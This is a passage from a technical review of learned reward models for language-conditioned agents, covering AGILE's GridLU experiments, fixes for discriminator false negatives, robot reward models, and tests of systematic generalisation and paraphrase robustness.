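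However, the swap lets the discriminator take a shortcut. If the false instruction names a red ball and the room contains none, the discriminator can reject the pair on the first frame, regardless of what the agent does. A second discriminator, the *Done Detector*, corrects for this. Its positives are complete expert demonstrations and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut short, all with their true instructions, so it has to learn to recognize a finished task. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

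Żołna and colleagues tested each method with three amounts of data. The full set was just large enough for behavioural cloning (copying the expert's actions) to succeed more than 99% of the time, their threshold for solving a task. That took 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. The smaller sets had an eighth and a sixty-fourth as many. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

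| Task and share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Fake Conditioning (agent's episodes) | The same with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| PickupLoc, all | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
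| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| PutNextLocal, all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 91.4 | 98.2 |

With both discriminators, the agent solved every task using an eighth of the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues write that Oracle Filtering did so too, but their results show that it reached 93.1% on PutNextLocal, and only 97.4% with the full set. So false negatives are not the only problem on that task. Fake Conditioning may do better there because it forces the discriminator to compare the episode with the instruction. Under Oracle Filtering, a discriminator with few demonstrations can still tell the expert from the agent's failures by memorising the demonstrations.

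Another of their experiments supports the diagnosis by bringing false negatives back. They added a discriminator that tells the agent's episodes from the expert's without seeing the instruction. With the smallest sets, this lowered Fake Conditioning's success rate from 90.3% to 64.2% on GoToLocal and from 91.4% to 59.4% on PutNextLocal.

The good results also depend on letting the agent end an episode with a special "done" action, which is unrelated to false negatives. Żołna and colleagues added this action to the end of every demonstration. When they let episodes run to the time limit instead, the success rate with an eighth of the demonstrations fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal. AGILE's episodes always run to the limit. Żołna and colleagues did not test AGILE's filter on BabyAI, so their results don't show which remedy is better.

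### Treating the agent's results as unlabelled

Fake Conditioning needs several instructions to swap. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, had proposed a remedy that works with a single task. They argue that the agent's results mix successes and failures, so the discriminator should treat them as unlabelled instead of negative.

Statisticians have a method for learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. If someone had sorted the agent's results, the loss would be

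$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}\big[-\log D\big] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big].$$

Nobody has a set of known failures. But the unlabelled data consist of successes and failures in known proportions, so the failures' part equals the total for the unlabelled data minus the successes' part:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-\log(1-D)\big]$$

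The expert's examples stand in for the successes on the right. The left side cannot be negative, but a large network can push the estimate on the right below zero by memorising the expert's examples. Xu and Denil therefore stop the estimate from falling below a floor, which they set at zero in their imitation experiments. (Their paper restates the loss in GAIL's notation with the expert and agent terms swapped in one place, so the general form is the one to copy.)

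Minimising this loss state by state, as before, gives an ideal score of $\eta p/q$, capped at 1, where $q$ is now the state's density among all the agent's results. When 80% of the agent's states are successes and $\eta$ is 0.8, the discriminator that checks only whether the instruction is satisfied gives those successes a score of 1, compared with 0.56 under the ordinary loss.

The correction doesn't help when the agent favours one goal state over the others. The goal state with $p = 0.25$ that takes up 60% of the agent's time scores 0.25 with $\eta = 0.6$, slightly less than before. The method assumes that the agent's successes are distributed over the possible goal states in the same way as the expert's, which is not true here. AGILE's filter would have protected this state.

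At $\eta = 0.5$, a common setting, the corrected and uncorrected scores also both cross 0.5 where $q = p$. In the ideal case, then, the correction would not improve a reward that uses AGILE's threshold. Any benefit at that setting must come from how real networks behave with limited data.

Xu and Denil did find such a benefit. They compared their loss with GAIL's on a simulated walking task and on two tasks for a simulated robot arm, lifting a toy banana and stacking one block on another. The discriminators received only camera images. On the walking task, all methods came close to the expert. On lifting, the agent trained with the new loss learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the agent trained with the new loss did much better but didn't reach the best possible performance.

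To find out what had gone wrong, both discriminators from the lifting task were tested on expert demonstrations that neither had trained on. GAIL's discriminator was memorising its training demonstrations: it kept recognising them as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones as the agent improved. The discriminator with the new loss accepted every demonstration in both sets throughout, and it accepted more of the agent's results as the agent improved.

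The method's weak point is the choice of $\eta$, because a value that was too low made the discriminator reject everything and one that was too high made it accept everything. Xu and Denil searched for the best value for each task, which was 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. The value should also rise during training as the agent succeeds more often, but they kept it fixed and acknowledged that this is not strictly correct. Choosing $\eta$ is much like choosing $1-\rho$ for AGILE's filter, since both are guesses at how often the agent succeeds.

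A constant $\eta$ makes more sense when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, because the share of successes in the recordings doesn't change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the loss in that setting with $\eta = 0.5$ throughout. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes the same correction for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data.

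*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) defends the older practice on the grounds that the agent does worse than the expert for the overwhelming majority of training, so its behaviour can serve as a negative signal. The AGILE learning curves partly support this, since agents with larger values of $\rho$ learned faster at first. But those agents began to deteriorate between a fifth and two fifths of the way through training, so the problem could affect most of the run.

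### The same fault in language models

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) encountered this problem in *Escaping the Verifier*, where they used examples of expert answers to train language models to reason. In their first design, a *critic* classified one answer at a time as written by an expert or by the model. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic's accuracy fell toward chance, and the model's reward became close to random.

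The remedy is to show the critic both answers to the same question and let it declare a tie. The critic scores 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the other, and a fixed amount in between for a tie. The experiments used tie scores of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60. Guessing between two equally good answers averages 0.5, slightly less than a tie, so training favors declaring a tie when the critic can't tell the answers apart. The model then gets a steady reward for a tie instead of a random one.

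On a set of mathematics problems, the smallest model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, 38.6% without the tie and 36.9% without the paired comparison. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence that adding the tie improves accuracy is not strong.

The critic still earns its reward by finding the expert's answer, even when the model's is better. This may matter most where good answers differ widely. In poetry writing, both the model's and the critic's rewards swung during training. Cai and colleagues leave open whether this reflected many equally valid styles or a fault in the method.

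*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the labels. It adds the model's reasoning to the positive examples when that reasoning reaches the same answer as the expert's. The negative examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted. Both groups then contain writing by the model and the expert, so style is a poor guide to the label. The method resembles Oracle Filtering, but it compares answers with the expert's instead of using a programmed check. It has a similar limit, because it works only when correct answers match, as they do in arithmetic, and two correct Ls built in different corners of the board don't match.

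Another approach keeps the labels the same but changes how the discriminator's score is converted into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better conversion formulas and reports more informative learning signals. A better formula can make training more stable, but no formula can separate a success from a failure if the discriminator gives both the same score.

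### Manufactured failures for robots

Recent reward models for robots often avoid false negatives by training on failure examples made from successful recordings, much as Fake Conditioning and the Done Detector do. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a demonstration video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and trains the reward to fall during that part. This imitates a failed attempt, so nobody has to record one. *RynnValue* (2026) pairs videos with instructions that don't describe them, so that the model learns to detect the mismatch instead of predicting steady progress whatever the video shows.

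Many such models still make mistakes that this kind of training is meant to prevent. *ProgressCompass* (2026) presents a reward model that estimates how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 to 100, and compares it with earlier models on 15 altered recordings. When a video stopped before the task was finished, ProgressCompass was off by 7.3 points on average, while RoboMeter and TOPReward were off by 32.7 and 50.3. When the robot did more than it was instructed to do, only ProgressCompass gave the correct final score of 100. The other models, which were never trained against an agent, gave a false negative by scoring a completed task too low.

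The correct score for an unrelated instruction is zero throughout, but three of the earlier models were off by 25 to 49 points. A fourth, VLAC, made no error on this test. However, it ended at −63.8 with the correct instruction, so its perfect result did not come from detecting that the unrelated instruction was wrong.

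## How well did the method work in its first tests?

On the first task, an agent trained with AGILE did almost as well as one trained on a programmed reward. The second task had no programmed reward, and the agent built the right shape in 58% of episodes.

Both tasks take place in GridLU's walled five-by-five grid. Blocks come in three shapes (circle, triangle and square) and three colours (red, blue and green). The agent can move over blocks unless it is carrying one. It uses a single "interact" action to pick up the block in its cell or put down the one it is carrying. The agent changes colour while it carries a block, so the image always shows the complete state of the world.

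### The Relations task

The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions built from five relations (above, below, left of, right of and in the same place as). An instruction can describe a block by colour, shape or both, which gives 15 possible descriptions. In 150 of the instructions, the agent has to move next to a block or onto it. In the other 840, it has to place one block beside another. The grammar can express every relation in two ways, so the 990 instructions describe only about half as many different goals. For example, the agent being to the right of a square is the same goal as the square being to the left of the agent.

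Each episode starts with the blocks that the instruction needs, one random extra block and the agent, all in random cells. Bahdanau and colleagues report at least 17 million combinations of instruction and starting board. An episode counts as a success if the programmed check identifies its last state as a goal state. AGILE never receives the result.

For comparison, they trained agents with the same algorithm, A3C, and the same settings, but with the ground-truth reward. Plain A3C learned more slowly than AGILE. It improved a great deal with *reward prediction*, an extra exercise in which the agent replays the moments before a reward and predicts whether one is coming. This strengthens the link between instructions and the states that satisfy them. The success rates are averages over five runs:

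| Agent | Source of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with reward prediction | programmed check | 99.9% |
| AGILE, module network | learned from examples | 99.5% |
| AGILE, plain-token network | learned from examples | 97.5% |

All of these scores are for instructions that the agents had trained on. Bahdanau and colleagues tested held-out instructions and immovable blocks separately.

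### Why a learned reward could beat a perfect one

AGILE learned faster than plain A3C, which is surprising because A3C's reward was never wrong. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the reward model's early mistakes helped. In the first 20 million of the 500 million training steps, its false positive rate was 20–50%, depending on $\rho$. The policy could therefore earn rewards for rough attempts at first, and had to become more exact as the reward model improved. The A3C agent got no reward until it happened to reach a perfect goal state.

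They offer this as a hypothesis, but the design of the comparison supports it. If the reward model had made no mistakes, AGILE's policy would have received the same rewards as A3C's, and the two should have learned at the same speed. Any real advantage must come from the mistakes, and it is hard to see how false negatives would help. A direct test would have been to add some false positives to the programmed reward early in training and see whether A3C learned faster.

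Other work found that false positives do harm. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied agents that played three games and received extra rewards from a vision-language model, a network trained on images or video paired with text. The model scored how closely the agent's behaviour matched an instruction. Agents with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. To find out why, the researchers built two artificial reward models, one that made false positives and one that made false negatives. The agents' final scores dropped more with the first.

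The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on expert recordings, whereas AGILE keeps retraining its reward model on the agent's mistakes, so its false positives can be temporary. When they persist, AGILE also performs worse, as it did in the runs where $\rho$ was too large.

Much larger reward models still make this kind of error. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model with four billion parameters to judge videos of a robot, and reports that the model labels too many failed attempts as successes when asked for a plain yes or no. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 attempts that people had also judged.

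### How accurate the reward model became

With $\rho$ at 25%, the reward model's agreement with the programmed check peaked at 99.5%. At that rate it misjudges one state in 200, or about one state in every seven episodes of thirty steps.

This figure measures how well the model recognises success, not how well a discriminator can tell the expert from the agent. High accuracy at telling them apart may not improve the policy. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-control model, the student, to imitate a more capable teacher. In one early configuration, the discriminator told the two apart with nearly 99.8% accuracy, yet the student succeeded in 25.4% of its test attempts, slightly below the 26.2% before this training.

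Bahdanau and colleagues measured the 99.5% agreement during training, so it covers only the states that AGILE's own policy reached. It is weak evidence of how the reward model would judge the states that a different policy would reach.

### How many examples it needed

A dataset of 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, was enough for a success rate above 50%. The best results took about 130,000 examples, or roughly 130 per instruction.

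Eight examples per instruction provide more training data than the number suggests, because instructions share words. Bahdanau and colleagues used the module network by default, and every instruction about red blocks helps to train its module for "red". About two fifths of the instructions mention red, so a dataset of 8,000 examples contains some 3,000 that help train that module. The plain-token network also has to learn the grammar, so it may need more data.

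The success rates for different dataset sizes are also the highest that training reached at any point. Only someone with a programmed check can find that peak, and a person who needs AGILE doesn't have one. Peaks can also mislead. As a control, Zhu and Wang once replaced their discriminator's rewards with random noise, and the student's success rate during training still reached 42% at its highest. (That figure comes from practice attempts, which include some randomness, so it is not strictly comparable with the 26.2% from the formal test.)

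Inefficient learning was a general problem at the time. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) warn in *BabyAI* that because of it, substantial research may be needed before people can teach agents language interactively. That paper introduced the environment Żołna and colleagues later used.

The amount of training may be a bigger obstacle than collecting the examples. AGILE's 500 million training steps amount to nearly 17 million episodes, which would take a single physical robot about 32 years at one minute per episode.

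### The Arrangements task

The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to the problem of the L made of red blocks. Each instruction names one of nine arrangements of four blocks, either alone or with one of three colours, which makes 36 instructions. Some arrangements are definite shapes, such as a square or a line, and others are looser, such as "connected". The grid always holds four square blocks of one colour. In half of the episodes it also holds four blocks of a second colour, and the instruction specifies which colour to use. Each episode lasts 45 steps.

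Bahdanau and colleagues trained the reward model on 100,000 examples and stress how small a part this is of the 390 million possible goal states. The larger number is less impressive once it is broken down. For the square, they count

$$16 \times 3 \times 25 \times 5{,}985 \times 2 = 14{,}364{,}000$$

goal states. There are 16 places for the square and three colours it can have. The remaining factors are the agent's 25 possible positions, the 5,985 ways to scatter the other four blocks and the two colours those blocks can have, none of which matters to the instruction. Over all nine arrangements, their count gives only 434 correct placements of the four blocks that do matter. "Connected" has the most, with 200, and even those would have had about 55 examples each if the dataset covered everything evenly. So the reward model had probably met every correct placement many times. The harder part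 was learning to ignore the rest of the board.

Bahdanau and colleagues measured success by judging the final boards of 200 episodes by eye. The agent had made the right arrangement in 92% of the episodes with four blocks and 24% of those with eight, or 58% overall. Both rates are far above chance, since four blocks dropped at random would form the requested arrangement about 0.4% of the time.

With eight blocks, the agent tended to work towards the right arrangement, but blocks of the other colour got in the way and it could not recover. This is plausible because an agent carrying a block has to go round all the others, and eight blocks fill about a third of the cells. If this explanation is right, the failures came from the policy, and the reward model correctly withheld the reward.

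But the reward model may also have accepted some wrong arrangements. Comparing its scores with the human verdicts on the same 200 boards would have shown which network was failing, but Bahdanau and colleagues report no such comparison. They also did not train an agent on a programmed reward for this task, so it is unclear how well any agent of this design could do with eight blocks.

### Choosing an agent without a check

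The 58% figure comes from one selected agent. Bahdanau and colleagues started ten training runs from different random seeds and saved copies of the agent during each run of 100 million steps. They chose the copy that earned the most reward from its own reward model, which was a fair procedure for a task without a programmed check. People then judged the chosen agent, so overly high rewards from the model could not directly inflate the result.

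It may well have picked the wrong agent, though. The reward model changes throughout training, so an agent that often earns reward from an early version with a low standard may be worse than one that earns reward less often from a later version with a higher standard. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, none of which involved language. Choosing agents by their learned reward worked poorly. For adversarial methods, it was usually worse than checking how closely the agent's actions matched the expert's, which Hussenot and colleagues attribute to the changing reward. Comparing the states the agent visited with those in the demonstrations worked best. AGILE could compare only final states, because its examples contain no others.

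*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) shows the problem within single training runs. On three simulated movement tasks, the return from the learned reward rose and then fell, but the true return did not follow this pattern. This is probably because the discriminator became more accurate as the agent improved and gave it more behaviour close to the expert's.

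A better agent may therefore have been among the nine that Bahdanau and colleagues did not choose. Or those nine may have been much worse than the chosen one, in which case someone who trained a single agent could not count on 58%.

The Relations results have the opposite weakness, because the programmed check was available for comparing values of $\rho$. Hussenot and colleagues found that researchers who use the true reward to choose a method's settings can greatly overestimate how well the method would do when that reward is unavailable. On their four hand-manipulation tasks, all three methods tested did much worse when the settings were chosen without the true reward.

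### Examples from a generator

Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a program to generate the examples for the Arrangements task instead of having people supply them. It drew random instances of each arrangement, in any position, rotation or reflection. To write it, they had to decide what counts as each shape, which is much of the work that AGILE is supposed to avoid. They say they could have written a reward for this task too, but chose not to in order to imitate a situation in which nobody can.

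The instructions were also artificial. A formal grammar generated them from about twenty words, each with one fixed meaning, so the reward model never received a vague request or a word that two people used differently.

The generator labelled its examples of finished tasks without error, but in real use people would find or label the pictures, and some of their labels would be wrong. The generator also drew its examples from the same distribution as the training episodes, so an expert's board and an agent's board differed only in their arrangement. Photographs taken by people would differ from a robot's camera images in viewpoint, and the robot's arm might be visible in only one of the two sets. The discriminator could then separate the expert's pictures from the agent's by whether the arm was visible, without learning anything about the instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues expect that both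 the labelling errors and the differences between images would need to be dealt with before AGILE could work in a three-dimensional world.

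## Does the learned reward apply to instructions it was not trained on?

AGILE achieved its high success rates on instructions that both networks had been trained on. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* also claims that the reward model learns to reward the agent accurately for instructions missing from the expert's examples. The main evidence is one short test, in which the agent did as well on new instructions as on old ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how the new instructions differed from the old ones.

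### Kinds of novelty

A test can change the board, the combination of words, the words themselves or the grammar:

- New starting position: the agent has practised "put a red circle above a blue square", but not from this board.
- New combination of known words: the agent has moved red circles and blue squares, but never one above the other.
- New word: the instruction mentions a yellow circle, and no training instruction contains "yellow".
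- New sentence structure: the agent must put a circle above "the square that is left of the triangle", and no training instruction places one relation inside another.

AGILE's main results already cover new combinations of starting position and instruction. The agent and three blocks can occupy the 25 cells in 303,600 ways. With the 840 instructions for placing one block beside another, that makes over 250 million combinations. Training ran for only about 17 million episodes, so most combinations the agent met were new to it.

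Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations *systematic generalisation*. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) traces the idea to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" will also understand "Mary loves John" the first time they hear it. A learned reward needs this ability because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than anyone can supply examples.

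AGILE cannot handle a new word such as "yellow", because its module network would have no module for it. Later agents avoid this problem by using a language network already trained on large amounts of text. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, used one in a grid game with a short written manual that describes which character carries a message, which one should receive it and which is an enemy. The test manuals used synonyms and paraphrases, such as "scientist" for "researcher", and gave characters new roles. The agent still won 96.6% of games when the characters moved in the same combination of ways as in training (one chasing, one fleeing and one standing still). When the combination of movements was also new, it won 51.6%. The new words did little harm, probably because the language network had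 already been trained on them.

### The held-out test

The AGILE researchers kept 10% of the 990 instructions out of training and then tested the trained agent on them. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* reports that the agent did as well on these as on the training instructions, but doesn't give a separate figure.

An agent that had memorised each instruction as a fixed code would have failed, because it would have had no code for a new one. Partial understanding would also have lowered the success rate. If an agent told to put a red circle above a blue square went by shape and ignored colour, it could confuse only four of the nine possible extra blocks with the ones it needed. When one of those four was present, it would choose correctly half the time, so it could still succeed in about 78% of episodes, far below the nearly 100% that AGILE reached in its main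 experiments.

The held-out instructions used only words and grammar that had appeared in training, though, so the test covered only new combinations of them.

The test also measured the agent, not the reward model. A trained agent acts on the instruction alone, so the reward model plays no part in a test episode. The two networks have similar designs, and the reward model may well have judged the new instructions correctly, but the researchers do not report its accuracy on them. A direct test would freeze the reward model and use it to train an agent on instructions that neither network had seen. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 24 simulated robot tasks and report that it generalises to new settings, but they used its rewards to train agents only on tasks from the same 24.

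### Instructions with a twin

The grammar can express every relation in two ways, so the 990 instructions form 495 pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "red circle above blue square" and "blue square below red circle".

This matters for the held-out test. If the researchers chose the 99 held-out instructions at random, each one's twin was equally likely to be any of the other 989, and 891 of those were in training:

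$$\frac{891}{989} \approx 90\%$$

So about 89 of the 99 held-out instructions probably had the same goal states as a different instruction used in training. This is an inference from the grammar; the researchers do not discuss it in connection with the test. For those 89, the expert had already supplied examples of the right goal states, and the agent had practised reaching them.

The result still has some value, because the string was new. In the module network, the twins use different relation modules and take the two objects in opposite positions, and nothing in the design makes them equivalent. A twin in training can help only if the network has learned to treat the two strings alike, which is a form of generalisation. However, the twins do weaken the claim that the agent could pursue new *goals*.

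Only about ten of the held-out instructions would have had no twin in training. If the agent had failed on all ten, its overall success would have dropped by about ten percentage points, which is too much to call "the same". But if it had succeeded on nine of the ten, the drop would have been only one point. A separate success rate for instructions without a twin would show whether the agent could follow them.

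### How much the given structure helps

AGILE's default network also receives the grammatical structure of each instruction. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) studied how much such information helps. Its networks looked at an image of five scattered letters and digits and answered questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?". With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

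In the hardest version, each left-hand symbol appeared in training with only one of its 35 possible partners. The networks trained on 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896. Every version had a million training examples, so any drop in performance on the harder versions came from seeing fewer different questions rather than fewer examples.

A module network with a tree structure like AGILE's solved every version. FiLM, a general-purpose network of the same type as AGILE's plain-token design, got 34.7% of the questions wrong in the hardest version, where guessing would get about 50% wrong. It got under 1% wrong when training covered all the pairs.

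The network's success also depended on how its modules were connected. When Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues connected the same modules in a chain instead of a tree, the network did barely better than chance in the hardest version, and it failed badly even with 18 partners per symbol. In a tree, one module can find the A, another can find the B, and a third can compare their positions whatever the symbols are, while a chain does not separate these tasks as cleanly.

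Networks that had to discover the right structure often didn't. One was given the tree layout but had to learn which words should control which module. Its error rate was 27.2% when the training questions paired each symbol with one partner, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. So slightly more varied training questions could make up for much of the structure the network wasn't given.

By this standard, AGILE's held-out test was easy. With a tenth of the instructions removed at random, training still pairs each block description with 12 or 13 of its 14 possible partners under any one relation. A pair held out under one relation also nearly always appears in training under another. In the question-answering study's easiest test of new pairs, training paired each symbol with 18 of its 35 possible partners, and MAC, another general-purpose network, had an error rate of only 0.5%. AGILE's plain-token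 network would therefore probably have passed AGILE's test too, though the researchers report no held-out result for it. We don't know whether either AGILE network would cope if training covered only a few pairs.

### Harder combinations

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder set of tests called gSCAN. An agent in a grid world receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and must produce the whole sequence of actions. The researchers trained a neural network on more than 300,000 demonstrations and withheld particular combinations from training. The table gives the percentage of test commands for which the network got every action right, averaged over three runs.

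| What was new in the test | Commands carried out exactly |
|---|---|
| Only the layout of the grid | 97.7% |
| "Push" for a heavy square that the agent had only pulled | 92.5% |
| The words "yellow square" for an object called just "square" in training | 55.0% |
| "Small" for a circle of a size never called small in training | 35.0% |
| A red square as the target | 23.5% |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7% |
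| A target to the south-west | 0% |

The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 points for yellow squares and 22 points for red squares, so the same network could learn a workable rule in one run and fail to learn it in another.

These agents learned from demonstrated actions and had no reward model, but two of their failures suggest which problems a reward model would also have. When the target was to the south-west, the network's attention (the weights that determine which cells it uses) fell on the correct cell. The agent ended up in the right row or column 63% of the time, but never produced the full route. A reward model would avoid this problem because it doesn't need to produce a route. When the instruction contained "small", the attention fell on the right circle in only 4% of the failed attempts. A reward model would also have this problem, because it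 has to identify the circle before it can score the result.

The 2020 scores no longer fairly represent what neural networks can do. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did well on most of the tests and beat more specialised designs. Many of the remaining errors came from the language, regardless of what was on the grid. The models also needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

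Robots still fail on some new combinations of object and location. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, to grasp one of five objects on a simulated table. During training, each object appeared in only three of five regions. When the researchers put an object in one of its other two regions, success fell from 44% to 0%. The arm still grasped some object in 31% of episodes, down from 57%, but it finished within five centimetres of the right one in only 2%, down from 100%.

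The instructions in this test were not new. SmolVLA had apparently learned where each object usually was instead of what it looked like. GridLU places every block at random, so AGILE's networks could not rely on position. But random placement doesn't guarantee success on a harder task. When Emukpere and colleagues scattered the objects over the whole table, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of episodes, even after 100,000 demonstrations.

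### The same instruction in other words

A paraphrase changes the words of an instruction, its structure or both, but keeps the same goal. Paraphrases therefore test whether a network responds to an instruction's meaning or to its wording.

Rewording an instruction often disrupts robot policies. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) shows cases where a single edit that preserves the goal significantly changes the success rate of π0 or π0.5, two widely used policies. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing reduced π0.5's success on two-armed tasks by 63.6% relative to the original instructions, nearly as much as the 72.2% reduction from leaving the instruction out. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates of 51% to 82% on paraphrased instructions for models that had no extra training on the new wording. The effect also varies by task. In *Do What You Say* (2025), π0 succeeded in 86% and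 92% of attempts on two reworded tasks.

A policy can also be robust to paraphrasing because it ignores the instruction. This is probably why ACT, another policy in the *Colosseum V2* tests, lost less than 1% of its success under paraphrasing. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LIBERO-Plus* that several models were largely unaffected by changes in wording, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the language completely. A policy can succeed without using the instruction if each scene in a benchmark suggests only one task.

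When a paraphrase causes failure, the network may still have extracted the right task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes running a policy on a paraphrase and replacing one set of internal features, just before the last stage of processing, with those from the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The language part had preserved the necessary information, but the part that chooses actions had mishandled it. This gives some support to AGILE's separation of "what" from "how", since a reward model doesn't choose actions.

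However, reward models also have trouble with paraphrases. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models 2,390 recordings of real robots, each with several wordings of the same goal, and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. Three language models had first removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. In a check on 210 paraphrases, this filter caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged.

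The table shows how often a model gave the same recording a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The last column covers rewrites that turn a description of an action into a description of the goal state, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action and goal exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
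| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

One odd score among about nine wordings counts as a contradiction, so the chance that any particular paraphrase reverses the verdict is lower than the contradiction rate. For RoboReward-4B, that chance was 4.5% in the last column. But when Jeung and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several recordings, models with more frequent contradictions led to worse picks, even when their average errors were similar.

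The two RoboReward models, which were trained on robot recordings with progress scores, were more consistent than the general-purpose models despite being smaller than most of them. They also had the lowest scoring errors, which matters because a model whose scores did not depend on the instruction would be perfectly consistent too. Their lead may be partly due to familiar material, since the benchmark's recordings come from the same project as the models. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more consistent. The largest Qwen3-VL model gave inconsistent scores more often than a version about a seventh of its size.

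Training can reduce this sensitivity. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models that score text and found that small changes that should not have affected how two answers ranked sometimes pushed accuracy below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including against other kinds of change. AGILE's loss has no term for this, so AGILE can learn that "red circle above blue square" and "blue square below red circle" mean the same only from the expert's examples, which show the same kind of board for both.

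## Does the learned reward carry over to new surroundings and to people's own wording?

Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether AGILE's reward model could be reused in a changed world. They trained the policy and reward model as usual, then made every red square immovable. The agent's success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy in the altered world using the frozen model's rewards, which raised the success rate to 69.3%.

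An agent told to put a red circle above a red square can usually do so by moving either block. Success may have fallen by about half, rather than to zero, because the trained policy sometimes moved the circle, and those attempts still worked. To recover, the policy had to learn not to move the square, which it could hardly have done if the reward model had stopped identifying correct boards.

The extra training recovered 17 of the 46 lost percentage points. Bahdanau and colleagues say that the agent could still carry out the instructions in almost all cases, which would put the best possible success rate near 100%. The geometry of the board suggests a lower limit, because a red square that can't be moved from the top row can never have a circle above it, and a fifth of the cells are in that row. The other three directions have the same problem at the other edges. Unless the researchers excluded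 such boards, no agent could succeed in much more than 80% of episodes, and 69.3% would be a fairly good result.

They did not retrain a policy on the programmed reward for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from the reward model. The test was also easy in one respect, because a board with an immovable square looks exactly like an ordinary board, so the reward model never had to score an unfamiliar kind of image.

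### New houses

Fu and colleagues ran a harder test in simulated houses. They tested their method, *language-conditioned reward learning* (LC-RL), on 1,413 tasks across 76 house layouts and 14 kinds of object. About half the tasks had the form "go to X" and the rest "move X to Y". The agent sees four small images, one for each compass direction, in which every pixel is already labelled with the type of thing it shows. The network has to work out which labels matter for the command, but it doesn't have to recognise objects from photographs.

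LC-RL is maximum-entropy IRL with the instruction as an extra input. For each task, it starts from ten demonstrations, calculates the best policy under the current reward, and changes the reward network's weights $\theta$ in this direction:

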